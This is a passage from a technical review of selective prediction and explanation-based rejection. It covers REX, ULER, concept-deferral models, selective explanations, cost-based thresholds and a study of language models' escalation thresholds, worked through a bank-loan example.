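The full version gave about 82 per cent of the final answers itself. With λ at 0.5, the penalty for asking outweighed the benefit, and accuracy fell to 83 per cent, about the same as an ordinary concept bottleneck model. The opaque model reached 88 per cent at the same λ.

The 98.4 per cent is probably too optimistic, because the dataset contained no human answers about the concepts and the authors assumed that people always answered correctly. In a test with bird photographs and 112 concepts, the authors simulated people who made mistakes. Deferring on concepts then gave no noticeable advantage over deferring only on the final answer.

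Even so, a photograph of a sparrow shows how the design can help. Grass covered part of the bird, and its back was hard to see. The model deferred to human judgment on 5 of the 112 concepts, including ones about the bird's underparts, bill and back. Some of the human answers were wrong, but with them the model identified the species correctly, when it would otherwise have chosen the wrong one.

Pugnana and colleagues presented the work at NeurIPS 2025, a major machine-learning conference. They assume that asking a person about a concept carries the same penalty, λ, as asking for the final decision, though they expect people to find concepts easier. If concepts are easier, a bank could set a lower λ for them and ask about them more often.

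The model defers when a person is more likely to be right, but it doesn't measure whether its reasons are acceptable. The bank controls the reasons by choosing the concepts. If no concept includes the weekday and no information leaks between the stages, the second stage can't use the weekday. This is close to Rudin's advice to use readable models.

Concepts can also make the rejector easier to understand. *DeCoDe* (2025) argues that users can't tell why a model defers if the decision depends on confidence scores or hidden representations, and proposes basing the decision on concepts instead. REX has a mild form of this problem because it gives each explanation a single score and does not identify which feature caused the rejection.

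### Repairing the explanation first

In *Selective Explanations*, Monteiro Paes, Wei and Calmon (2024) developed a way to correct an inaccurate explanation without discarding the prediction. Their method identifies explanations likely to be inaccurate and recalculates only those.

The method addresses the amount of computation SHAP requires. With 12 features, an exact calculation requires 4,096 runs of the predictor. An approximation that adds the features in 12 random orders requires 145 runs. A second model, trained to estimate the relevance scores in one step, requires less computation. Its estimates are often good but sometimes far off. In one example, the predictor classified a restaurant review as negative. The second model missed the phrase "not amazing" and gave the wrong role to "Better than".

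Monteiro Paes and colleagues tested two ways to find the fast explainer's poor explanations. In the first, they trained 20 copies of the explainer from different random starting points and measured how much their explanations of a case differed. In the second, they trained another model to predict how far each fast explanation would be from a more thorough one.

The bank decides what share of cases may keep the fast explanation. For the others, the method runs the slower calculation and takes a weighted average of the two results. Suppose the fast explainer gives the weekday −0.45 and the slower one gives −0.05. If the weight on the fast result is 0.2, the new score is 0.2 × (−0.45) + 0.8 × (−0.05) = −0.13. The method sets the weights in advance, using other cases, by finding which average comes closest to a careful calculation. Cases with similar uncertainty get the same weight.

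Averaging can help even when the faster estimate is suspect, because that estimate still contains some information and the slower calculation also has random errors. On two of the four test datasets, the slower explanations were on average less accurate than the faster ones. On those datasets, replacing the faster explanations with the slower ones made the results worse, but averaging the two improved them.

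The detection step worked well. The table shows the average squared error of the cheap explanations, compared with accurate reference explanations.

| Dataset | All cases | Half with the lowest estimated uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.014 | 0.003 |
| News sharing | 0.032 | 0.025 |
| Restaurant reviews | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| Toxic text | 0.032 | 0.007 |

Recalculating only a fifth of the explanations improved the worst ones on every dataset. The errors cannot be compared between datasets because the scores differ in size.

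In this method, a good explanation is one close to an accurate SHAP calculation. If the predictor did use the weekday, the repaired explanation will show that more precisely, and a loan officer will still object to the explanation. The method would complement REX by removing some of the explainer's mistakes before REX judges the explanation.

This repair method is also safer than rerunning SHAP whenever somebody dislikes the result, because recalculation depends on the estimated error rather than on how plausible the reasons look. It can therefore catch a false explanation that a loan officer would accept because it lists income and debt.

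The table compares what the designs judge, what they learn from and what they do with a case that fails.

| Design | What it judges | What it learns from | What it does next |
|---|---|---|---|
| **REX** | Relevance scores, faithfulness and stability | Labels that combine human judgments with the machine measures | Withholds the prediction and explanation, and passes the case to a person |
| **ULER** | Relevance scores | Human judgments of explanations | The same as REX |
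| **SceneRejector** | Which of the expected objects the classifier used | Whether each prediction was correct | Rejects the prediction |
| **L2loRe** | Distance to the nearest counterfactual | Past cases, which it uses to set the distance threshold | Rejects the case and gives a written reason |
| **Deferring concept bottleneck model** | Whether a person is more likely to be right about a concept or the final decision | Correct answers and people's answers | Asks a person for that answer, then continues if it was a concept |
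| **Selective explanations** | How inaccurate a cheap explanation is likely to be | Disagreement between cheap explainers, or their distance from slower calculations | Recalculates the explanation and keeps the prediction |

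## Scoring the rejector and setting its threshold

REX gives every explanation a score. A bank that uses it still has to check how well the scores separate good explanations from bad ones and decide how low a score must be before an analyst takes over the case.

### Bad explanations that get through

Stradiotti and colleagues report the percentage of bad explanations among accepted cases, where the system issues its output, and among rejected cases, at rejection rates from 1 to 25 per cent. A good rejector accepts few bad explanations and rejects few good ones.

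Suppose 330 of 1,000 cases have bad explanations and the system rejects 250 cases. If it picks them at random, about 33 per cent of the explanations will be bad in both the rejected and accepted sets. A perfect rejector rejects 250 cases with bad explanations and accepts the other 80, which make up 10.7 per cent of the 750 accepted cases. The worst possible rejector rejects only cases with good explanations, so it accepts all 330 with bad ones, which make up 44 per cent of the accepted set. A more realistic rejector might reject 150 cases with bad explanations and accept 180, which make up 24 per cent of the accepted set.

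To get the general bounds, let γ be the share of all explanations that are bad, ρ the rejection rate, and *q* the share of rejected explanations that are bad. The system rejects a share ρ*q* of all cases that have bad explanations, and accepts the remaining γ − ρ*q*. Dividing by the size of the accepted set gives:

bad share of the accepted set = (γ − ρ*q*) ÷ (1 − ρ)

For a given dataset and rejection rate, either percentage therefore determines the other. The bounds on the bad share of the accepted set are:

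- lowest: (γ − ρ) ÷ (1 − ρ), or 0 once ρ reaches γ;
- highest: γ ÷ (1 − ρ), or 1 once ρ reaches 1 − γ.

The table applies them to the five datasets in the simulated tests of REX, at a rejection rate of 25 per cent.

| Dataset | Bad explanations overall, and after random rejection | Accepted set, perfect rejector | Accepted set, worst rejector |
|---|---|---|---|
| iknl (breast cancer) | 33% | 10.7% | 44% |
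| sleepstage | 60% | 46.7% | 80% |
| celeba | 33% | 10.7% | 44% |
| adult (income) | 27% | 2.7% | 36% |
| compas (reoffending) | 43% | 24% | 57.3% |

A perfect rejector would leave a larger share of bad explanations on the sleep data than a random one would on any other dataset, so curves from different datasets can't be compared directly. Stradiotti and colleagues also plot an average over all five datasets. At a rejection rate of 25 per cent, that average would be about 39 per cent for a random rejector and 19 per cent for a perfect one, so readers should judge the averaged curve against those figures, not against zero.

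A fairer comparison is the share of the possible improvement that each rejector achieves. The realistic rejector in the example reduced the bad share from 33 to 24 per cent. The best possible result was 10.7 per cent, so the rejector achieved 40 per cent of the possible improvement. A rejector that did equally well on the sleep data would leave a bad share of 55 per cent.

### What AUROC adds and hides

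AUROC measures how well the scores rank good explanations above bad ones. It doesn't depend on how common bad explanations are or on the threshold, which makes it easier to compare across datasets. But it summarizes performance across all thresholds, while a bank uses only one.

Two rejectors can both have an AUROC of 0.75 on the same 1,000 cases but rank the explanations differently. Rejector A gives half of the bad explanations the lowest scores and ranks the other half randomly among the good ones. Rejector B gives half of the good explanations the highest scores and ranks the other half randomly among the bad ones.

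| Rejection rate | Bad share of accepted set, A | Bad share of accepted set, B |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25.6% | 31.2% |
| 25% | 19.8% | 27.5% |
| 60% | 19.8% | 8.1% |

A bank that can review a tenth of its cases should choose A, while one that wants to issue only the safest 40 per cent should choose B. AUROC also can't help choose the threshold, because it stays the same when every score is raised by the same amount.

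### Scores for error-based rejectors

The usual equivalent for error-based rejection is the accuracy-reject curve, which Hendrickx and colleagues describe as the accuracy of accepted predictions at each rejection rate. When the prediction is a number, researchers often plot a measure of risk, such as mean squared error, against coverage, the share of cases the system accepts.

These curves also have a bound. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) compares real classifiers with one that ranks every right prediction above every wrong one, and calls the shortfall in accuracy the selective classification gap. For a predictor that is right 90 per cent of the time, a perfect ranking would raise accuracy to 94.7 per cent after rejecting 5 per cent of cases, and to 100 per cent after rejecting 10 per cent. The bound assumes that a perfect confidence score could identify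 every error. Whether somebody repays a loan depends partly on luck, so no real rejector will reach that bound. Disagreement among the people who rate explanations likewise prevents rejectors from reaching the bounds for explanation quality.

Rabanser splits the gap into five sources of error and shows that calibration alone can't fix a bad ranking. If a rejector ranks bad explanations above good ones, converting its scores into accurate probabilities while keeping their order will not help.

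A rejector can be perfect at catching wrong predictions and useless at catching bad explanations, or the reverse. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 predictions are wrong, and bad explanations are equally common among right and wrong predictions. The table shows the results when the system rejects 250 cases. The perfect error-based rejector rejects all 100 wrong predictions and picks the other 150 cases at random.

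| Rejector | Bad explanations in accepted set | Accuracy of accepted predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 33% | 90% |
| Perfect at finding bad explanations | 10.7% | 90% |
| Perfect at finding errors | 33% | 100% |

Good explanation-based rejection would even lower some error-based scores. Hendrickx and colleagues describe one such score, combined quality, which is the share of cases where the system accepts a right prediction or rejects a wrong one. The example scores 90 per cent without a rejector but only 70 per cent with the perfect explanation-based rejector, because 225 of the 250 rejected predictions were right.

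The choice of score also affects the threshold. When Punzi and colleagues tuned L2loRe on the COMPAS data, they rejected 1.5 per cent of predictions when maximising combined quality and 59.5 per cent when maximising the accuracy of accepted predictions, just under their cap of 60 per cent. Combined quality penalises rejecting a right prediction as much as accepting a wrong one, so rejection improves it only when a prediction is more likely to be wrong than right. Accuracy on accepted cases does not penalise rejection, so it often keeps rising until the rejection rate reaches a cap.

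### Setting the threshold by workload

Stradiotti and colleagues suggest two ways to choose REX's threshold τ. One is to match the rejection rate to the number of cases people can review. If the bank receives 1,000 applications a week and its analysts can review 100, it sets τ so that a tenth of the explanations in a validation sample (cases set aside for tuning) score below τ.

The sample used to set the threshold needs to be large enough to keep the rejection rate close to its target. With 200 cases, the size of most of the validation sets in the tests of REX, a threshold meant to reject 10 per cent will usually reject between 6 and 14 per cent of new cases. The analysts could get between 60 and 140 applications a week, even if the mix of applicants stays the same. The bank could instead send them the 100 applications with the lowest-scoring explanations each week, but whether a person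 reviews an application would then depend on who else applied that week.

The other suggestion is to set the rejection rate to the share of bad explanations in the training data. With 330 bad explanations in 1,000 cases, the system rejects 330. If 200 of the rejected explanations are bad, it has rejected 130 good ones and issued 130 bad ones. The two mistakes are equally common under this rule, which makes sense only if they are about equally serious. On the sleep data, people would have to decide 60 per cent of cases. The published curves stop at a rejection rate of 25 per cent, below the share of bad explanations in every dataset, so they do not show how REX performs under this rule.

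A third approach is to cap the share of issued explanations that are bad. This suits a bank that thinks it owes every applicant a decent explanation. If 33 per cent of all explanations are bad and the cap is 10 per cent, even a perfect rejector must reject 25.6 per cent of cases. If only 60 per cent of the explanations it rejects are bad, it must reject 46 per cent of cases. The bank may then decide that it needs a better predictor or explainer.

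### Setting the threshold by cost

Casati, Noël and Yang (2021), in *On the Value of ML Models*, proposed scoring a system by the value it produces when people handle the cases it rejects. Sayin, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking and Recomputing the Value of Machine Learning Models*, write the average value per case as:

value = ρ*V*ᵣ + (1 − ρ)[α*V*꜀ + (1 − α)*V*_w]

Here α is the accuracy of the accepted predictions, and *V*ᵣ, *V*꜀ and *V*_w are the values of a rejection, a correct prediction and a wrong one. Only their relative sizes matter, so we can set the value of a rejection to 0, a correct prediction to 1 and a wrong one to −*k*:

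value = (1 − ρ)[α − *k*(1 − α)]

A value of 0 means the system is no better than sending everything to people, and a negative value means it is worse. If a prediction has probability *p* of being right, issuing it has an expected value of *p* − *k*(1 − *p*). This is positive when *p* is greater than *k*/(*k* + 1), so that is the confidence threshold.

For the bank, a wrong decision costs $2,000 and a review costs $400. Compared with a review, a correct automated decision saves $400 and a wrong one costs an extra $1,600. So *k* is 4 and the threshold is 0.8, the same as under Chow's rule. Dividing $2,000 by $400 would give a *k* of 5 and a threshold of 0.83, which is too high, because even a wrong automated decision saves the cost of a review.

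The formula shows why accuracy is a poor way to choose a model. Accuracy equals value only when *k* is 0, which means a wrong prediction does no more harm than a rejection. Sayin and colleagues tested several models on book reviews. The most accurate was right 74.2 per cent of the time, compared with 70.4 per cent for logistic regression, a much simpler method. With *k* at 4, the more accurate model had a value of −0.16 and logistic regression had 0.10.

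Like Chow's rule, the threshold *k*/(*k* + 1) works only if the confidence scores are accurate probabilities. If they are not, the bank can recalibrate them, or try many thresholds on validation data and keep the one that yields the highest value. Casati and colleagues show that recalibrating the scores without changing their order adds nothing to the second method.

Someone also has to supply the costs. *Filtering instances and rejecting predictions to obtain reliable models in healthcare* (2025) chooses a threshold by minimising a weighted combination of performance, rejection rate and confidence, but the designer still has to choose the weights. In *How do you feel?*, Lammerts, Lippmann and colleagues (2023) sought the views of the people affected by surveying 160 people about a fictional social media platform that was supposed to detect hateful posts. Some participants could use any number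 to show how strongly they agreed or disagreed with a decision, so a reaction twice as strong should get a number twice as large. Ratios such as *k* can be calculated from these numbers, but not from answers on an ordinary five-point scale.

Participants appeared to mind more when the platform treated a harmless post as hateful than when it missed a hateful one. When one error is worse than the other, each type of prediction needs its own threshold, which Sayin and colleagues also derive. If *k* is 4 for a wrongly approved loan and 9 for a wrongly refused one, the bank should require a confidence of 0.8 for approvals and 0.9 for refusals.

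### Adding a cost for bad explanations

The value formula has no term for explanations. As an illustration, which does not come from any of these papers, suppose that issuing a bad explanation costs *b*, in the same units, and that a share β of the accepted explanations are bad:

value = (1 − ρ)[α − *k*(1 − α) − *b*β]

For a single case, let *s* be the probability that the explanation is bad. The system should issue the output when:

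*p* > (*k* + *bs*) ÷ (*k* + 1)

With *k* at 4 and *b* at 0.5, the confidence threshold is 0.8 when the explanation is certainly good and 0.9 when it is certainly bad. With *b* at 1, a certainly bad explanation raises the threshold to 1, so the system should reject the prediction, however high its confidence.

In the original loan example, the predictor assigns a 90 per cent probability to the applicant defaulting. The expected cost of an error is $200 and a review costs $400, so refusing the loan without a review saves an expected $200. The bank should defer the case only if giving the weekday as the main reason does more than $200 of harm. If the rejector assigns only an 80 per cent probability to the explanation being bad, the harm has to exceed $250.

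The bank could estimate that harm with Lammerts and colleagues' survey method, by asking people to compare a correct refusal that has a nonsensical explanation with a wrong refusal. But the total harm may not be proportional to the number of nonsensical explanations. Casati and colleagues warn that frequent errors can cause extra damage, such as a loss of customers' trust. Similarly, customers might overlook one odd explanation but complain publicly about a hundred.

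### When the analyst is less accurate

The scoring so far gives every rejection the same value, however well the analyst decides the case. If the predictor would be right in 90 of 100 rejected cases and the analyst in 80, deferring to the analyst is worthwhile only if the better explanations are worth more than the ten correct decisions lost.

At $2,000 each, the ten decisions are worth $20,000, so the gain has to exceed $200 per case. If a review also takes $200 of the analyst's time, the gain has to exceed $400. And if only 60 of the 100 rejected explanations were really bad, only those 60 cases can benefit, which raises the figure to $667. In general, the break-even gain from replacing one bad explanation is:

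[(*m* − *h*) × *E* + *t*] ÷ *q*

Here *m* and *h* are the accuracy of the machine and the human on the rejected cases, *E* is the cost of an error, *t* is the cost of the analyst's time, and *q* is again the share of rejected explanations that are bad. The break-even gain would fall from $667 to $333 if the analyst were as accurate as the predictor, and to $167 if the analyst were right in 95 cases.

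The calculation assumes that the analyst always gives a good explanation. It also requires accuracy figures for the rejected cases, which may differ from the averages over all cases. To estimate these figures, the bank should record the predictions it withholds and compare them with the analysts' decisions and, where it made the loan, with whether the borrower repaid.

### Sharing one review budget

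A bank that wants to catch both wrong predictions and bad explanations has to divide its analysts' time between them. In the example with 1,000 cases and 250 reviews, a perfect explanation-based rejector lets through 80 bad explanations and 75 wrong predictions. If the bank instead uses 100 reviews to catch all the wrong predictions and the other 150 to catch bad explanations, it lets through no wrong predictions and 147 bad explanations. This prevents 75 more wrong predictions but lets through 67 more bad explanations, which is worthwhile if a wrong prediction does more harm than a bad explanation.

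Rejecting a case when either rejector flags it makes the workload hard to predict. Two rejectors that each hold back 10 per cent of cases will together hold back 19 per cent if their choices are unrelated, but only 10 per cent if they choose the same cases. This rule also misses cases that both rejectors score as moderately bad.

A better method is to rank all cases by the expected harm of issuing the output and review as many as the budget allows. In this invented example, an error costs $2,000 and a bad explanation costs $500.

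| Applicant | Chance of error | Chance of bad explanation | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 10% | $600 + $50 = $650 |
| B | 10% | 80% | $200 + $400 = $600 |
| C | 20% | 60% | $400 + $300 = $700 |
| D | 2% | 20% | $40 + $100 = $140 |

If the analysts have time for two cases, they should review C and A. If each rejector were allotted one review, the analysts would get A and B, and the bank would issue the decision on C without review, even though its expected harm is the greatest. If the bank knows how accurate its analysts are on different kinds of application, it should reduce each case's expected harm by the harm it expects from their mistakes before ranking the cases.

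This method needs probabilities, but REX's classifier produces only a score based on distance from a boundary. Platt scaling can convert the score to a probability, which Chen describes as passing the output through a learned sigmoid (S-shaped) function. The conversion needs rated explanations that REX did not train on.

### Language models that decide when to escalate

A language model that makes a decision may also choose whether to act or ask a person. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) measured the thresholds that eight models applied when nobody had told them the costs. The main tasks were predicting hotel cancellations, loan approvals, whether people would call a comment toxic, and which of two films a user would prefer.

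Each model received a case and a hint giving the accuracy of a simple rule on cases of that kind. It made a prediction, then chose whether to act on it or escalate. The researchers fitted a line through the escalation rates at different accuracies and took the accuracy at which a model would escalate half the time as its implicit threshold.

| Model | Implicit threshold |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% |
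| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | over 100% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | over 100% |

By Chow's rule, the best threshold is 1 − 1/*R* if an error is *R* times as bad as a review. GPT-5-mini therefore acted as if an error were about twice as bad as a review, and GPT-5-nano as if it were about 11 times as bad. A threshold over 100 per cent means that the model would usually escalate even if it were certain to be right, which no value of *R* would justify. These figures are rough, because some models' escalation rates did not fall steadily as accuracy rose. But the differences between models are large, and neither a model's size nor its family predicted them.

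Telling a model the penalties for errors and escalations helped most when it could also reason at length. When an error was penalised four times as heavily as an escalation, Qwen3.5-9B made the better choice in 62 per cent of cases without help, 64 per cent when it was told the penalties, and 79 per cent when it could also reason. GPT-5-mini rose from 65 to 87 per cent with both.

After fine-tuning to write out the cost calculation, Qwen3.5-9B chose correctly nearly 100 per cent of the time, including on the film task, which it had not trained on. It had learned to apply a threshold using the accuracy figure supplied in the hint, but not to judge its own accuracy. Without the hint, it made up a figure, usually between 75 and 85 per cent, and chose correctly only 48–68 per cent of the time at the same cost ratio.

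A bank that uses a language model should therefore measure the model's threshold before relying on it to escalate cases, and again after switching models. The bank could also use the model only for predictions, estimate their chance of error from past cases, and apply its own threshold in separate software. The study varied only how likely a prediction was to be right, so it doesn't show whether a model would escalate a correct decision that it couldn't explain well.

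## What the tests of REX found

Stradiotti and colleagues tested REX on simulated judgments of explanations and on soccer fans' judgments. Its AUROC was between 0.67 and 0.99 on the simulated judgments, but only 0.64 on the fans' judgments. The lower figure is the better guide to how well REX would imitate a bank's loan officers, because only the soccer judgments came from people.

### Simulated judgments

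In the simulated tests, a linear predictor made decisions on five datasets, SHAP explained each decision, and a fixed rule labelled each explanation good or bad. The rule combined cutoffs for faithfulness and stability with a list of features that a good explanation should or should not use. The tests compared REX with four other rejectors at rejection rates from 1 to 25 per cent. One of the four rejected the least confident predictions, as an ordinary error-based rejector would.

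Confidence had an AUROC of 0.62 on the breast cancer data and 0.24 on the sleep data, where random ranking would give 0.5. On the sleep data, then, more confident predictions tended to have worse explanations. Suppose 600 of 1,000 sleep predictions have bad explanations and the system rejects the 250 it is least confident about. If confidence follows bell curves of equal width for good and bad explanations, only about 75 of those rejected will have bad explanations. The bad share of the accepted set then rises from 60 to 70 per cent, so rejecting cases at random would work better.

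One possible reason is the labelling rule, which required an explanation to use at least three of four listed features. A very confident prediction may depend on only one or two strong signals, and its explanation would then fail the rule. Reversing the confidence ranking would give an AUROC of 0.76, which is quite good, but finding out that it needs reversing requires a set of labelled explanations, which could be used to train REX instead.

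Epistemic uncertainty may be a more useful measure. It comes from a model's lack of knowledge about a case, which the model's confidence may not reflect. In *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Mikriukov, Montavon and Höhne (2026) found that higher epistemic uncertainty was associated with less stable explanations across four tabular datasets, five types of model and four explanation methods. It also distinguished faithful explanations from unfaithful ones.

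This doesn't contradict the result on the sleep data, where most of the bad explanations failed only because of the feature list. A bank could use epistemic uncertainty to flag explanations that may be unstable, which would take less computation than running the explainer eleven times on every application. It would still need people's ratings to catch an explanation that accurately and consistently lists the weekday first.

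The simulated tests also can't show whether REX could remove all bad explanations from the accepted set, because every dataset had more of them than REX could reject even at the highest rejection rate.

### ULER on eight datasets

The earlier tests of ULER used eight datasets, with a random forest in place of the expert. Stradiotti and colleagues trained each rejector on 70 per cent of the explanations, tuned it on 10 per cent and tested it on the rest. They repeated this ten times. The table shows the average AUROC for ULER and three of its eight competitors. The predictor chose between two outcomes in the first four datasets and estimated a number in the last four.

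| Dataset | ULER | PASTA | Faithfulness | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| compas (reoffending) | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| creditcard | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| adult (income) | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| churn | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| news | 0.91 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| wine | 0.93 | 0.55 | 0.74 | 0.50 |
| parkinson | 0.87 | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| appliances | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
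| **Average** | **0.87** | **0.66** | **0.62** | **0.57** |

Averaged over the datasets and rejection rates, ULER left about 31 per cent fewer bad explanations in the accepted set than random rejection, and about 20 per cent fewer than PASTA. Confidence was close to useless for finding bad explanations on most datasets, but it scored 0.85 on churn. A company with data like the churn dataset would gain little from an explanation-based rejector, because its error-based rejector would already reject many of the badly explained cases. The bank can't tell from these tests which kind of dataset it has, so it still needs its own audit.

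Both methods were tested on the income and reoffending data. When "bad" meant disagreeing with the random forest, 2 per cent of the income explanations and 5 per cent of the reoffending ones were bad. Under the later rule, the figures were 27 and 43 per cent. The share of bad explanations therefore depends heavily on who or what judges them, so a bank shouldn't use a figure from somebody else's benchmark.

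The test on the income dataset is also weak because only 2 per cent of the explanations were bad. Each test set held 400 of the 2,000 explanations, so it contained only about eight bad ones. ULER's AUROC of 0.85 comes from comparing those eight with the rest, although repeating the test on ten random splits helps a little.

### Changing the explainer or the judge

Stradiotti and colleagues repeated the ULER tests with LIME instead of SHAP. In another run, they kept SHAP but replaced the random forest with a support vector machine, a model more like the predictor. ULER had the highest or joint-highest AUROC on every dataset in both runs, but its results changed a lot.

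| Dataset | SHAP, random forest as judge | LIME, random forest as judge | SHAP, support vector machine as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| compas (reoffending) | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| creditcard | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.99 |
| adult (income) | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| churn | 0.92 | 0.74 | 0.95 |
| news | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| wine | 0.93 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| parkinson | 0.87 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| appliances | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.94 |

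On the wine data, switching to LIME reduced ULER's score from 0.93 to little better than chance. On the reoffending data, the same switch gave it a perfect score. LIME tended to produce more similar explanations for the predictor and the random forest, which made the disagreements easier to spot. A bank that changes its explainer should therefore collect new ratings and test its rejector again, even if the predictor stays the same.

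The tests of REX also used LIME and labels from a language model. The labels are a useful check on the feature lists, but they record what another machine rated acceptable, so they can't show whether REX would agree with a loan officer.

Some of the figures for ULER's competitors look like copying errors. In the main results, the rows for stability and complexity contain the same eight averages and standard deviations, with three neighbouring pairs swapped. A rejector that uses how unusual each case is has identical results with SHAP and LIME on all eight datasets, even though changing the explainer changes which explanations count as bad. ULER's lead over PASTA doesn't depend on any of these figures, but the rankings of the weaker competitors are less certain.

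### What the rejector needs to see

ULER judged only the relevance scores, and it did worse when given more information. Adding the prediction lowered the average AUROC from 0.87 to 0.82, and adding the details of the case lowered it to 0.71. Stradiotti and colleagues blame the small number of labels. The news data has 58 features, for example, so adding the details doubles the number of inputs to 116.

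The tests of REX can't show whether a rejector should see the details of a case. The labels in these tests depended only on faithfulness, stability and which relevance scores were zero, and REX received all of these. Including the applicant's income could therefore only add noise, although a loan officer would need it to judge the relevance score for income. A bank with several thousand ratings should test the rejector with and without case details on its own data.

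Adding altered copies of the rated explanations raised ULER's AUROC by only about 2 points, and it requires people to flag individual scores. The authors think this is worthwhile where the stakes are high, since flags take little effort to collect. Without the copies, ULER still beat the best competitor on each dataset by about 12 points on average. A bank could reasonably start with plain ratings and ask for flags later.

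### The soccer study

An expected-goals model estimates the probability that a shot will score. Broadcasters show these estimates on television, and clubs use them to recruit players. Stradiotti and colleagues trained a simple version on 21,337 shots taken in the English, French, German and Spanish top divisions in 2015–16. It used five features:

- the distance from the ball to the goal;
- the angle between the ball and the posts;
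- the goalkeeper's distance from the goal line;
- the goalkeeper's distance from a line through the middle of both goals;
- the distance to the nearest defender.

They then used SHAP to explain the model's predictions for 1,050 shots from Italy's top division. The model was fairly good at telling goals from misses, with an AUROC of 0.81.

The authors recruited 175 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, to judge the explanations. All of them watched and played soccer and lived in European countries where it is popular. Each person rated 30 explanations, and each explanation got five ratings. Participants earned £3 each for about 25 minutes, or 10p per rating, so the 5,250 ratings cost about £525 before any charges from the website. Ratings from loan officers or radiologists would cost far more.

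For each shot, participants first saw a diagram of the players' positions and the predicted probability. They read how the prediction compared with the average of 10 per cent and rated how much they agreed with it. They then saw the explanation, in which arrows showed how far each feature raised or lowered the probability, and rated how consistent it was with the way they would explain the probability themselves. Both ratings used a five-point scale. Finally, they answered the question "Which features are being used incorrectly, if any?" and could choose several.

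The authors put the first two questions on separate screens so that people's opinion of the prediction would influence their opinion of the explanation less. A psychologist helped design the study. In two pilot studies, people tended to give the same explanation similar scores when they saw it again.

The analysis covered 149 participants and 718 explanations. It left out people who failed attention checks, gave every explanation the same rating or never flagged a feature, and explanations on which the raters disagreed strongly. Participants found an average of 1.8 wrong scores in the bad explanations (those with an average rating below 3) and 0.7 in the good ones, so the ratings and the flags broadly agreed.

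On these 718 explanations, REX had an AUROC of 0.64, PASTA 0.53 and confidence 0.46. Confidence was the gap between the probabilities of the two outcomes, so a shot with a 1 per cent chance of scoring had a confidence of 0.98 and one with a 40 per cent chance had 0.20. Since most shots miss, high confidence usually meant that a shot was very unlikely to score, and fans liked the explanations of such shots no better than the others.

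ULER had scored 0.63 on the same data, so adding faithfulness and stability made no noticeable difference. Each measure by itself had an AUROC of 0.55, the same as random rejection happened to get in those runs. This is some evidence that people's opinions of an explanation have little to do with whether it is accurate or repeatable, at least when they have no way to check.

Random rejection should average 0.5, so its score of 0.55 also shows roughly how noisy the results are. Each test set had only about 144 explanations. The difference between ULER and PASTA was statistically significant in a paired t-test (p < 0.01), but the repeated runs reused the same 718 explanations. The test treats the runs as independent, so it probably makes the result look more certain than it is.

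PASTA was also at a disadvantage, because the authors had to remove its image network and keep only the simple scoring layer. The comparison shows that REX works better than this cut-down version on soccer data. Comparing REX with other ordinary classifiers trained on the same ratings would have been more informative.

### What an AUROC of 0.64 would mean for a bank

Suppose 330 of 1,000 loan decisions have bad explanations and the bank rejects 250 of the 1,000 decisions. Random rejection would catch about 83 of the bad explanations. With an AUROC of 0.64 and the same bell-curve assumption as before, REX would catch about 120. The share of accepted decisions with bad explanations would then fall from 33 per cent to 28 per cent. A perfect rejector would reduce it to 10.7 per cent.

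More than half of the cases sent to the analysts would then have good explanations. In the earlier example where the analyst was less accurate than the predictor, replacing a bad explanation had to be worth $667 if 60 per cent of the rejected explanations were bad. If only 48 per cent are bad, it has to be worth $833. A rejector this weak is hard to justify unless reviews are cheap or bad explanations do serious harm.

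### Why the simulated results are better

The simulated labels came from quantities that REX received or could calculate from the relevance scores. Someone who knew the cutoffs and the feature list could write a short program that labelled every explanation correctly. An AUROC of 0.99 therefore shows that REX can learn a fixed rule from examples, which is much easier than predicting what people will think of an explanation.

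Unlike REX, confidence had no access to the answer in these tests, so its poor results are weak evidence of how the two would compare in practice. On the soccer data, where neither had access to the answer, REX beat confidence by 18 points.

The simulated task may have been too hard in one respect. The rule treats relevance scores of 0 and 0.001 as opposites, but they are almost identical inputs to a support vector machine. This may be why REX reached only 0.67 on one dataset even though a perfect rule existed.

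ULER's simulated tests were less circular, because ULER had no access to the random forest's explanations. But the random forest applied the same learned pattern to every case, whereas people can get tired or change their minds. ULER only had to learn which of the predictor's explanations tended to depart from the random forest's pattern.

Stradiotti and colleagues attribute the low soccer results to the subjective task and the variation between raters. They add that with a single expert, ratings are more consistent and performance approaches that of the simulated tests, but the only single expert in their tests was another model. A real loan officer may be more consistent than five soccer fans, but she may judge an explanation by details of the case that REX doesn't receive. In the soccer test, the fans could see where every player stood, while REX received only the list of scores and the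 two machine measures.

Borderline labels would also reduce the AUROC, because no rejector could predict them reliably. If three people rate an explanation 2 and two rate it 4, the average is 2.8 and the explanation counts as bad. If one of the three had chosen 3 instead, the average would be 3.0 and the explanation would count as good.

### The explanations that people disagreed about

The authors removed an explanation if the standard deviation of its ratings was above 1.25. This rule would exclude an explanation rated 1, 1, 3, 5 and 5 but keep one rated 2, 2, 3, 4 and 4. The results omit 332 of the 1,050 explanations, nearly a third.

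Removing contested explanations makes sense when the aim is to learn from clear examples. But a bank can't remove them from its incoming applications, so REX would have to score them too. Its AUROC on all 1,050 explanations would probably have been below 0.64, because an average of strongly conflicting opinions is a poor label.

These cases may also benefit most from a second opinion. If half of a bank's officers think that six years in the same job should count for more and the other half disagree, the bank has to settle its lending policy before it can say which explanations are bad. It could train a separate model to predict which cases raters will disagree on and send those to a senior analyst. The discarded soccer ratings would be good data for testing this.

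### Limits, replies and later work

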